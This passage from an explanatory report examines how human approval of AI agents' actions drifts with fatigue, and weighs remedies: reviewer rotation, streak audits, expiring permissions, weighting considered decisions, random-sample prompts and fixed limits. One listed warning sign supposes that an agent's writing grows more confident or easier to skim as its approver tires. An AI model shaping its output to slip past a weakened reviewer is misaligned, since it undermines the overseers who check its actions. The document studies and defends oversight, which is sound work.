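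Participants took about 11 minutes, so the study can't show whether rules prevent a standard from drifting over months. It does suggest that a rule doesn't offer much protection unless it settles the question in advance. Such a rule can also block actions the user wants. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for.

### Rotation, audits and warning signs

Yu and colleagues recommend, but did not test, rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests. There is a precedent in airport security, where EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time on X-ray images. But *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time. Rotation could restore attention and limit each person's exposure, but it would also bring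 in people who know less about the project and may be worse at recognising harmful proposals. If the reviewers all see prompts from the same agent, their standards could still move together.

Yu and colleagues also propose streak audits, in which a second person checks long runs of approvals by one reviewer. It is difficult to choose how long a run should trigger an audit. The careful approver from the first section, who accepts 96% of a safe agent's proposals, has a 13% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so auditing every run of that length would often flag someone who had done nothing wrong. They also suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects in the code they approved, which is also untested.

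The warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues list in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* have uneven support. Their paper reports no tests of its own. They cite studies of AI-assisted decisions and of alerts in medical software for two signs, falling review times and fewer disagreements with the system. They cite research on airport screening for planted errors. They propose two further signs themselves: whether approvers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its approver tires.

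This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge staff. People may then change their behaviour to improve the figures. For example, a developer whose manager tracks review time can leave each prompt open longer.

### Keeping learned policies from drifting

A learned oversight policy can make a brief lapse permanent unless its permissions expire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses, and checkpoints at which the user must renew them. Such features seem to be rare in research systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found only a few works that address permissions directly, and these had mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire. Most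 of the five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) did let users control permissions after granting them.

When permissions expire, users see more prompts, and tired users may respond by granting broad permissions again. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then became less reliable. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it in people. Expiry also can't undo a loosening of the developer's risk standard, because the developer would apply the looser standard when renewing the permission.

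Another remedy is to give considered decisions more weight than quick ones. Suppose a developer approves 50 dangerous migrations unread and refuses 50 others after reading them. A policy that counts all 100 answers equally will predict a 50% chance of approval. If each unread approval counts for a tenth as much, the prediction falls to 9%, low enough for Hedwig to ask. This requires identifying which answers were considered, and review time is a poor guide to that. Opening the full list of changes or running a test would be better evidence. Developers may do this mostly for alarming proposals, though, which would leave the policy with little evidence about routine ones.

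Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a developer who refuses a migration because a sale is on has not ruled out migrations in general.

A policy should also keep prompting the developer about a random sample of the actions it would normally allow. In the earlier example, the policy ran 600 of 1,000 actions automatically, so the developer's true approval rate could have been anywhere from 37% to 97%. If the policy had prompted the developer about 60 of those 600 and the developer had approved 54, the likely range would have narrowed to between about 87% and 96%. The sample adds 60 prompts, most of them for harmless actions, and is useful only if the developer reads them. It would also miss most very rare dangers.

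Fixed limits offer more protection, because no number of approvals can relax them. The owner could require a tested backup before any production migration, or forbid the agent from deleting customer records. In the small model of agent and approver, even a weak pull towards the original cut-off eventually stopped the rise in risk, and a firm limit should stop it sooner.

A limit can also preserve a standard that ought to change. Suppose an agent improves until 1% of its proposals are harmful instead of 5%, but the policy keeps the old cut-off of 1. Compared with the new best cut-off of 1.83, the old one lets through about 3 fewer harmful actions per 1,000 proposals but refuses about 124 more harmless ones. For an approver with a K of 19, preventing those 3 actions justifies only about 50 needless refusals. The owner would do better to fix the amount of expected harm the shop will accept and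 adjust the cut-off in response to good evidence about the agent.

That amount may also need to change, for instance if the shop starts storing medical information. Someone other than the daily approver should then make the decision, based on incident records, trial runs and blind reviews. At NASA, by contrast, the manager who imposed the launch constraint on the booster joints could also waive it.
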